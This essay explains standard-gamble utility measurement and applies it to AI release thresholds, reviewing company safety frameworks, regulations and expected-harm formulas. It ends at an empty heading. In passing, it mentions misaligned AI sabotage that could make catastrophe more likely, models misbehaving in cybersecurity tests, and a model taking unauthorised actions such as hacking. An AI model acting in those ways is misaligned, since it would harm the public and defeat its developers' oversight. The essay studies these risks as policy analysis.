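# Measuring the risk tolerance of AI developers' safety decision-makers with gambles, and whether the results can justify release thresholds

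## How can choices between gambles show what someone values?

The standard gamble measures how much a person values an outcome. The person chooses between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that could turn out better or worse. The measure is the odds at which the person finds the two options equally good. Health economists use this method to measure how bad people consider different illnesses to be. The people who decide whether to release a new AI model face a similar choice, though they rarely say how much risk they would accept.

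One could ask the chief executive of an AI company to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the first, the company holds a new model back for a year. In the second, it releases the model today, with chance *p* of large benefits (such as revenue and new medicines a year sooner) and chance 1 − *p* of a catastrophe that kills a million people. Would the executive release the model if *p* were 0.9? What if *p* were 0.999?

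The release is a *gamble*, an option that gives one of several outcomes with stated probabilities; many texts call it a lottery. The year's delay is the *sure option*. The benefits and the catastrophe are the *anchor outcomes*, the best and worst results in the question. *Utility* is a number for how much a person values an outcome. The analyst first gives the best anchor a utility of 1 and the worst 0. The *expected utility* of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

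### From an answer to a number

Asking the executive to rank the three outcomes would be easier, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart the outcomes are in value, which one has to know to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with four outcomes that someone has ranked and then numbered 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of the outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 from an even chance of those numbered 0 and 5. If the top outcome is numbered 10 instead of 5, the ranking stays the same, but the second gamble now has the higher average, 5 to 3.

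Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using probability itself as the ruler. The analyst starts with a high *p*, at which the executive would release, and lowers it until the executive finds release exactly as good as delay. That value of *p* is the *indifference probability*. Suppose it is 0.999. The expected utility of release is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

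because the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. The executive finds delay exactly as good as this gamble, so delay must have the same utility, 0.999. The indifference probability therefore *is* the utility of the sure option.

On this scale, the benefits are 0.001 above delay and the catastrophe is 0.999 below it. The executive's answer therefore implies that the difference in value between delay and the catastrophe is 999 times the difference between delay and the benefits. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that a higher indifference probability means the person will run less risk in pursuit of the best outcome, which suggests that they see less to gain from it compared with what they could lose. The same answer gives the executive's *risk tolerance*, the highest probability of a stated harm that a person would accept for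 a stated benefit. Here it is 1 − 0.999, or one in a thousand.

Interviewers can find the indifference probability in several ways. In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, a study of breast reconstruction, the interviewer gave each patient a choice between a certain good result and a gamble between an excellent result and a poor one. The interviewer started the chance of the excellent result at 100% and lowered it in steps until the patient chose the certain result. Other interviewers alternate between high and low probabilities, a format known as "ping-pong".

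Online surveys can show all the steps at once. In *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025) gave 302 members of the British public a table with eleven rows. Each row offered a choice between ten years of life with seizures from a brain tumour and a gamble that would lead to either ten years of perfect health or a painless death within a week. The risk of death ran from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points, and the row at which a person switched between the two options gave the utility. The mean utility was 0.504 for one mild seizure a year, in which the patient stays aware, and 0.337 for at least one seizure a week that impairs awareness.

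Taken literally, the first figure means that the average respondent would accept nearly an even chance of death to be rid of one mild seizure a year. The descriptions also included worry and social isolation, but that is still a startling amount of risk, and a reason to check such answers before relying on them. The ten-point steps are also far too coarse for the executive's question, because someone who would accept a 5% risk of death switches at the same place in the table as someone who would accept 0.1%.

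### What has to be true of the person's preferences

The arithmetic above relied on the assumption that people judge gambles by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced that assumption with four conditions, or axioms, on a person's preferences.

- *Completeness*: given any two options, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if the person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then they find C at least as good as A.
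- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if the person finds B at least as good as A, they still do when each comes as part of a gamble with the same chance of the same third outcome.

The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought completeness was the most questionable of the axioms, partly because some choices are so hypothetical that a person may feel unable to make an honest decision about them. A choice between a year's delay and a million deaths could easily be one of these. The executive will give some answer if pressed, but may not have had that preference before the interview.

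The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument. An executive who prefers release to delay, delay to cancelling the model, and cancelling to release would pay a little to swap each plan for the one they like better. After three swaps, they would be back at the first plan with less money.

The standard gamble relies most directly on continuity, since without it there might be no probability at which a person is indifferent. Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, a person would accept some gamble containing it if its chance were small enough. Some people reject this when the outcome is death, and a later section discusses their case. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which means accepting a small chance of death for a small gain.

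Independence is the rule that a preference between two options should not depend on what they have in common. Suppose the executive prefers delay to release, then learns that a regulator may ban the model, with the same probability whichever they choose. The possible ban should not reverse the preference. In experiments, many people break this rule, and some do not regret it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern also needed the technical assumption that only the overall probabilities of the outcomes matter, not how many stages produce them. Stefánsson lists this as a separate axiom. For example, a one-in-ten chance of getting a one-in-ten chance at a prize is equivalent to a one-in-a-hundred chance at the prize.

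They proved that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This lets an analyst use a person's answers about a few gambles to infer their preferences between others. Suppose the executive's utility is 0.999 for a year's delay and 0.9996 for a three-month delay. A safety audit that is equally likely to take three months or a year then has an expected utility of 0.9993. The executive should prefer the audit to an immediate release with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe (0.999), but should prefer immediate release if the risk is one in two thousand (0.9995).

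The theorem guarantees only consistency. Someone who would accept a 50% chance of a million deaths in return for a slightly better chatbot can satisfy every axiom. The theorem also doesn't imply that the person calculates expected utilities, only that they choose as if they did.

### Why two people's utilities do not compare

The analyst chose 0 and 1 as the anchors for convenience. Assigning −1,000 to the catastrophe and 0 to the benefits would work equally well, and would put the year's delay at −1. The executive's ranking of gambles would stay the same, and the step from the delay down to the catastrophe would still be 999 times the step up to the benefits. In general, if *u* is a correct set of utilities for a person, so is *a* × *u* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. The person's choices between gambles determine the ratios between differences in utility but not the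 zero or the unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures with different zeros and units.

One person's utilities therefore can't be compared with another's without some further assumption. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, two travellers prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Each is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. On a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, each therefore has a utility of 0.75 for Bangkok. Their choices between gambles would be identical even if one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other thought it only the least bad of the three.

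Risk tolerances are easier to compare. An executive who would accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of the catastrophe for the stated benefits tolerates more risk than one who would accept only one in a thousand. But their answers don't show whether the first executive cares less about the deaths or more about the benefits. Averaging their utilities would require deciding how much weight to give each person's 0-to-1 scale, which choices between gambles can't determine.

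### Fixing the probability instead

The analyst can also fix the gamble at a release with a 0.999 chance of the benefits and vary the length of the sure delay. The executive prefers a week's delay to the gamble, but prefers the gamble to a ten-year delay. The delay in between that the executive finds exactly as good as the gamble is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. If the executive's indifference probability for a year's delay was 0.999, the certainty equivalent should be a year.

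These two methods are known as probability equivalence and certainty equivalence. Farquhar (1982), in *Utility Assessment Methods*, reviewed about two dozen procedures for measuring utility, and *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes these two as the most widely used. In theory, they yield the same utilities. Certainty equivalence needs a sure option that comes in amounts, such as money or months, whereas probability equivalence works for any outcome that a person can rank between the anchors. Both ask the person to find the exact point of indifference, which the statistician Nozer Singpurwalla (2009), in *The Utility of Reliability and Survival*, considers cumbersome. Choosing between one sure option and one gamble is easier, and Singpurwalla proposes estimating the indifference point from many such choices.

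Certainty equivalents can also be used to define attitudes to risk. An even chance of winning or losing £5,000 has an average payoff of zero. A *risk-neutral* person is indifferent to this gamble, and a *risk-seeking* person accepts it. A *risk-averse* person rejects it, and would still reject it if the prize were slightly larger. More generally, a risk-averse person's certainty equivalent for a gamble over something desirable is lower than the gamble's average payoff. In expected utility theory, this is because each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so losing £5,000 would lower the person's utility by more than winning £5,000 would raise it.

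All of these definitions refer to an amount. Singpurwalla's amount is reliability, the chance that a machine survives its mission. A risk-neutral person would be indifferent between a certain reliability of 0.9 and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of a perfect machine and a 0.1 chance of a useless one. A risk-averse person would need a higher chance of the perfect machine to accept the gamble. The catastrophe, the delay and the benefits in the executive's question are not different amounts of one thing, so an executive who will accept only a one-in-a-thousand risk is not risk-averse in this sense. They may think that a million deaths are far worse than a late product.

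Critics object that expected utility theory leaves no room for a person's feelings about risk itself. Stefánsson describes two people who both insist that every pound is worth the same to them. One eagerly accepts an even chance of winning or losing £100, and the other refuses because they detest gambling. The theory has to represent the second person as someone for whom extra pounds are worth less and less, which that person denies. Economists have traditionally answered that this does not matter as long as the utilities predict the choices. That answer seems adequate for prediction, but less so if the executive's 0.999 is supposed to show how bad a catastrophe would be, since part of the number may come from a dislike of gambling.

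### Accepted risk and estimated risk

The question states the probability of a catastrophe, so the executive doesn't have to estimate it. The answer shows what the executive values, which people readily confuse with what the executive believes about how likely the model is to actually cause a catastrophe.

In early 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used a gamble to describe his own risk tolerance. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for everyone learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". If it is 0.02, and the catastrophe has a utility of 0 and learning the answers has a utility of 1, then carrying on without the answers has a utility of 0.98 for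 him.

Some readers took the figure as an estimate that AI had a 2% chance of causing such a catastrophe. The following month, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson pointed out that he had made no such claim in the earlier post. He then estimated a probability of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction. His tolerance and his estimate happen to match, but either could change without the other. One commenter on the first post accepted the tolerance of 0.02 and argued that nobody could reasonably put the actual risk below about 0.3. If the commenter was right, the risk would exceed the tolerance, which would count against going ahead. The comparison is loose, though, because Aaronson stated the tolerance for one particular benefit, and AI may bring others or fail to bring that one.

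Real decisions mix beliefs and values. An executive who releases a model may think catastrophe very unlikely, or may think it fairly likely but mind it less than other people do, and the release alone does not show which. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a rich enough set of preferences can reveal both beliefs and values. For instance, someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. The standard gamble fixes the probabilities in advance, so only the values remain to be found. This works only if the person accepts the stated odds. If an executive is told the risk of catastrophe is one in a hundred but answers as if it were one in ten thousand, because that is what they believe about their own model, they will seem to tolerate a hundred times more risk than they really do.

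## How do AI developers and governments decide what is too risky to release?

Deciding whether a model is too risky to release requires an estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the leading AI developers promised to publish thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, as quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). Most of the thresholds they later published describe what a model can do, and they rarely include a probability of harm that the company would accept.

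### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards once a model can guide a science undergraduate through making a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The same developer might promise not to release a model that adds more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people.

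Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled because such thresholds state directly how much risk is too much. Capability thresholds are easier to apply, because a developer can test what a model can do but can only guess how many people will try to misuse it. They therefore recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which abilities would create that much risk, and then base release decisions mainly on whether a model has those abilities.

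Suppose 200 people a year try to carry out such an attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success without AI. The yearly chance of a successful attack is then about one in 5,000. The limit allows an extra one in 10,000, so the developer can accept a model that raises each person's chance to at most 1.5 in a million. Biologists can then ask which skills would help that much and design tests for them. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain, which is a good reason to rely on tests of ability from day to day. But a developer who skips the first step still accepts some risk at the threshold, without working out how much.

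Most developers don't seem to have set a numerical risk tolerance. Anterola and colleagues report that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve company policies in 2025 and found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the lack of a numerical risk tolerance was one of the gaps that nearly all the companies shared.

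### What Anthropic dropped

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic did not quantify "acceptable", but this commitment implied that the company would stop if it thought the risk was too high.

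Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, no longer had that sentence. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, describe two reasons Anthropic gave. One was that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals and lose its chance to do safety research. The other was that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could mean very costly safeguards or even a pause.

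The old commitment was also weaker than many people thought, because an escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Williams and Freund were at first mostly worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They later took a more favourable view, because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment that the company would not follow. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic had never stated what level of risk was acceptable, and so outsiders could not have checked whether it kept the old promise. But when a company has promised to stop at some level of risk, outsiders can at least ask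 what that level is.

### What the thresholds trigger now

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. For each of the policy's four capability thresholds, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe in a particular respect.

| Area | Ability that crosses the threshold | What the developer should argue |
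|---|---|---|
| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Replacing the few experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause such harm |
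| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly being able to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | The AI will not carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | No user, thief or insider will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and the AI is unlikely to cause it on its own |

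In three of the four rows, the judgement of acceptable risk depends on the word "significantly". A model that raises the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to two in a million doubles it, while one that raises the chance from 1% to 1.1% increases it by only a tenth but adds a thousand times as much risk. Careful people could disagree about which increase is significant, and the policy has no figure to settle it.

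These are also recommendations for the whole industry, and in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. It promises to delay a model until it can make the strong argument only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. If its competitors can all make strong arguments of their own, it promises to delay until it matches their precautions. Its other commitments are more modest, such as keeping its safeguards against existing kinds of weapons at least as strong as they are now.

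Crossing a threshold may have little effect, as the automated-research threshold shows. In August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). On 10 November, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that Anthropic had dated the safety documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, a day earlier. In that documentation, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the documentation covered only that model, while the filing was about where the research is heading.

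At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical AI development inside the company, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and published reports on the results. It calls for a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't yet matched. Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily mean that the present danger is high. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

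### Weighing the benefits

Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether, and if so why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This is the part of the policy closest to the executive's gamble, and it is the right comparison for someone deciding between release and delay. But the policy doesn't specify how much benefit would justify a given risk, such as how many medicines arriving a year sooner would make up for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths. The people who approve the report have to decide that themselves.

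At Anthropic, two people usually decide whether to go ahead, so an analyst who wanted to know how much risk the company accepts would have very few people to interview. Experts draft the report and collect comments from colleagues, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination". They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose the board, after they have decided. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose much of the risk anyway.

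In August 2026, they approved a report concluding that Anthropic's continued AI development passes a cost-benefit test. The blogger thezvi summarised the report's list of benefits in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Most concern Anthropic's conduct as a developer: it held back a powerful model for an extended period, supported some safety laws, built robust safeguards and published information about its own failures. These are reasons to prefer Anthropic to a less careful company at the front of the field, but they are not much help in deciding how much risk the public should bear for better AI. Thezvi says Anthropic "cannot be objective" about the answer.

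### How low is "low"?

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, it promised Risk Reports that would "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but the main ratings in the August report are in words rather than numbers. In documentation for two later models, Anthropic said that since the previous report it had changed its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI to "low rather than very low", because it was more uncertain after companies disclosed incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic would keep a more capable model for internal use without slowing its overall development work.

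The rating rests on a chain of claims in the headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low", and unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to thezvi, these claims together implied that the risk was very low, but Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because it was less sure of them than before. The rating therefore combines Anthropic's estimate of the risk with its confidence in that estimate, which a decision analyst would want to know separately.

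Anthropic gave numbers for one threat, a state or other well-funded group that develops a new biological weapon much worse than COVID-19. As thezvi reports them, the chance that a given group tries is 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is also 1% to 10%. If it succeeds, the chance that someone releases the weapon, deliberately or by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a risk per group of one in 200,000 to one in 500 per decade. With ten such groups, the range would be one in 20,000 to one in 50, which matches the totals thezvi quotes. The top of that range is about 0.2% a year.

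thezvi thinks some of these inputs are much too low, since large states have often tried to build such weapons and dangerous germs have escaped by accident. Even if they are right, 0.2% a year is not obviously a small risk. Anthropic points out in the report that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A fifth of that chance would still imply tens of billions a year. Anthropic sums up the biological risk as low but not negligible, and thezvi finds that reasonable for now, while also calling 2% per decade enough to make it "a super important risk to contain". Someone else could accept every number and consider the risk far too high. They would be disagreeing with Anthropic about values, and the word "low" makes that hard to see.

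### A real choice between release and delay

In November 2026, Anthropic faced nearly the same choice as the one in the executive's question. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company delayed a release because it feared that criminals would misuse the model or that the model would take unauthorised actions, such as hacking. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He added that the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

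The decision reveals only a little about Anthropic's values. It suggests that the company thought six weeks of work would reduce the risk enough to justify losing six weeks of benefits. It doesn't reveal how much risk the company would accept in January. The four thresholds would not have settled that either, since none of them concerns hacking by criminals. Anthropic appears to have applied a standard that wasn't in its written policy. This is reassuring about its caution in this case, but it gives outsiders no way to predict its next decision.

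In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) objects to framing the choice as a gamble. He recalls people who imagined that building AI was like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this was "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation", because developers can change the odds through their choices. He is right that the odds are not fixed, and a question about "releasing the model" is a poor one if it doesn't describe the safeguards. But some probability of disaster remains once the safeguards are in place. The company then has to choose between releasing the model at those odds and spending longer improving them, so it still needs to know what odds are good enough.

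### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anterola and colleagues compared Anthropic's wording with OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025. OpenAI sets two capability levels in each area of risk. A model reaches the "High" level for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

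OpenAI's definition of severe harm is unusually specific: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, and OpenAI's leaders judge what probability is acceptable without a numerical limit.

Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking is closer to a risk threshold. A model crosses it by giving attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so the threshold covers both, though it gives no figure for either. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching DeepMind's threshold. This could happen if the model were good at hacking but few criminals had both the means and the wish to use it.

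Like Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind also take other developers into account. OpenAI considers how much risk its model adds to the risk that other developers' models already pose. DeepMind warns that its framework will protect society only if other developers take similar precautions.

### What the law leaves to developers

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under Commitment 4 of its safety chapter, they write their own criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, they must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must justify how they use the tiers,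 include a safety margin, and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

This makes the developer's judgement explicit, so regulators can question it. But the Code contains no common limit that would rule out a developer willing to accept a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster. That developer and one who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance could both write criteria in the required form.

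American state laws are more specific about the size of the harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. SB 53 applies these figures to a single incident and requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". It sets no probability above which a developer may not release a model, but it requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use.

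The harms that these documents cover differ widely in scale. If a terrorist used a model's advice to kill 60 people, the attack would count under SB 53 but would be far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands of people. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and the company deals with the statutory definitions in separate documents. Executives who were asked how much "catastrophic risk" they would accept would therefore have different harms in mind, so an interviewer would have to specify the number of deaths.

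Amodei would like the federal government to have more say. Johnson reports that Amodei discussed two ways to slow AI development: limiting the computing power used for AI research, and blocking the training and release of new models until developers have built suitable safeguards. Amodei favours the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer, and he suggested that Congress could let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted. Even if officials at the centre required excellent tests, they would still have to decide what result is good enough, as companies do now.

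### Turning the thresholds into expected harm

Anterola and colleagues tried to make the companies' thresholds comparable by expressing them in one unit. For each kind of attack, they calculate

expected yearly harm = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the difference between this figure with the model and without it, added up over all the kinds of attack.

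For example, suppose criminals attempt one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $300 million, so the model has added $200 million. The study then weights this result by how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own servers has a weight of 1, and restricted access has a lower weight. Publishing the model for anyone to download can have a higher one, because users can then remove its safeguards.

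Many attacks have several stages that must all work, so improving the odds at each stage can sharply raise the chance that the whole attack succeeds. With five stages and a 50% chance of getting through each, about 3% of attacks succeed. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70%, about 17% succeed. According to the study, the best public evidence of AI's skill at such attacks comes from tests in which AI agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. But these tests don't directly measure how often real criminals would succeed.

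The current amount of cybercrime is also uncertain. The study starts from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It treats the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. A 1% increase caused by a model would add $5 billion a year using the first figure, which is above SB 53's $1 billion threshold, but only $166 million using the second, which is well below it. The comparison is rough because SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, while the estimates cover a whole year.

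For hacking, the study found that OpenAI's High level and DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum standard is feasible there. OpenAI's Critical level had no equivalent at DeepMind or Anthropic, and Anthropic had no hacking threshold. The researchers chose illustrative inputs for their calculation and do not intend the results to determine releases. They use the harm figures in SB 53 and the RAISE Act as benchmarks, but legislators wrote those figures to define which incidents count as catastrophic, not to limit the expected harm a developer may add in a year. Setting such a limit requires a value judgement that better data on hacking can't supply.

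For biological weapons, the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to support any number. For automated AI research, they proposed measuring whether a model breaks the previous trend in AI progress instead of measuring expected harm. They consider this already workable because it fits the wording of all three companies, but it returns to measuring what AI can do without estimating the harm that would follow.

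## How would a set of utilities turn into a release threshold?

Utilities can supply the number that most company policies leave out. As before, the benefits of release have a utility of 1 and the catastrophe has a utility of 0. Call the utility of a year's delay *w*, and the chance of catastrophe after release *r*. The expected utility of release is the chance of the benefits, 1 − *r*, so release is better than delay when

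*r* < 1 − *w*

An executive whose utility for delay is 0.98 should therefore release a model if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%, and delay it if the chance is higher.

The 2% limit is the risk tolerance the executive stated when they answered the gamble question, so the calculation adds no information. For a choice this simple, a developer could ask for the limit directly, without using utilities. The calculation becomes useful when a decision involves more outcomes than any single question covered, because the developer then has to combine the answers to several questions consistently.

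### Adding a lesser harm

Suppose the release also has a 10% chance of causing a lesser harm, such as a long wave of cyberattacks on hospitals. In a separate question, the executive gave this outcome a utility of 0.9, which means they find it exactly as bad as a 10% chance of the catastrophe. The expected utility of release is now

(0.9 − *r*) × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 + *r* × 0 = 0.99 − *r*

This is greater than 0.98 only if *r* is below 1%, so the lesser harm has halved the limit. The executive never answered a question about this mixture of outcomes, and few people could work out the limit by intuition. If there are more kinds of lesser harm, the analyst multiplies the probability of each by 1 minus its utility, then subtracts the results from 1 − *w* to get the limit on *r*.

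The limit is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in *w* can change it a lot. If the true value of *w* is 0.97, the limit is 2%. If it is 0.99, the limit is zero, and the executive should not release the model if there is any risk of catastrophe. An error of 0.01 in *w* can therefore double the limit or reduce it to zero. The same error in the utility of the lesser harm would move the limit by only a tenth of a percentage point, because that harm has only a 10% chance of occurring. An interviewer with limited time should spend most of it on estimating *w*.

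The limit also covers only one release. A developer that releases ten models, each with an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, runs an 18% risk overall. Regulators in other industries often avoid this problem by setting limits per year. Koessler and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

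### How rivals change the limit

So far, delay has carried no risk of catastrophe. But if rivals are building similar models, one of them may cause a catastrophe while this developer waits. Call this background risk *q*. The expected utility of delay falls from *w* to (1 − *q*) × *w*, and the rule becomes

*r* < 1 − (1 − *q*) × *w*

Going back to the case without the lesser harm, if *q* is 5% and *w* is 0.98, the limit is 6.9% instead of 2%.

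In this version, *r* is the total chance of catastrophe if the developer releases, including any caused by rivals. Five percentage points of the 6.9% would be there even if the developer didn't release, so releasing can add at most 1.9 points. The 6.9% therefore doesn't mean the executive has become more reckless.

Several companies argue in their policies that one developer's pause may not lower the total risk, and the formula can represent this argument. Suppose the developer's model has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe, and releasing it first would keep a rival's model with a 5% chance off the market. Release lowers the total risk from 5% to 4%, so it is the better choice even for an executive who wouldn't mind a delay at all.

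The argument fails if the rival will release its model regardless. If the two risks are independent, the total risk after both releases is about 8.8%, which is over the limit. In this case (1 − *q*) multiplies the expected utility of both options and cancels out, so the limit on the developer's own model is 2%, the same as without rivals. Dangerous rivals therefore justify a riskier release only if that release displaces their models or makes them safer.

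The formula also assigns surviving a rival's release no higher utility than an ordinary delay. If the rival's model would bring the same new medicines, and the executive cares more about the medicines than about the company's revenue, the executive loses little by holding back. The limit then drops towards 5%, and the executive should release only if the release adds almost nothing to the total risk.

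Beliefs about rivals can easily affect the limit more than the utility does. Raising *w* from 0.98 to 0.99 lowers the 6.9% limit by about one point, while raising *q* from 5% to 10% increases it by almost five. The cautious executive from the first section, whose utility for delay was 0.999, would have a limit of 20.1% if they believed the background risk was 20%. A colleague with a utility of 0.98 who sees no background risk has a limit of 2%. The cautious executive would tolerate far less risk for the sake of the benefits, yet has a limit ten times as high. An interviewer who measured only *w*, even perfectly, would therefore have little idea what either of them would do.

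Each developer's background risk also depends on what the others decide. Two developers might each have *w* = 0.98 and a model with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, in a market that goes entirely to whoever releases first. If each expects the other to release, their limits are 6.9%, so both try to release first. If each were sure the other would wait, their limits would be 2% and both would wait. Both would then be better off, with an expected utility of 0.98 instead of at most 0.95.

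Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, analysed a more detailed model in which firms divide their resources between speed and safety. Spreading the same resources over more firms increases both total speed and the risk of doom. When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) even though achieving it has negative expected value. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they might as well try to win. The researchers found that mergers and ways for firms to commit to caution can sometimes help. A developer that treats *q* as fixed may overlook the chance to lower it by agreement.

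### Waiting for better evidence

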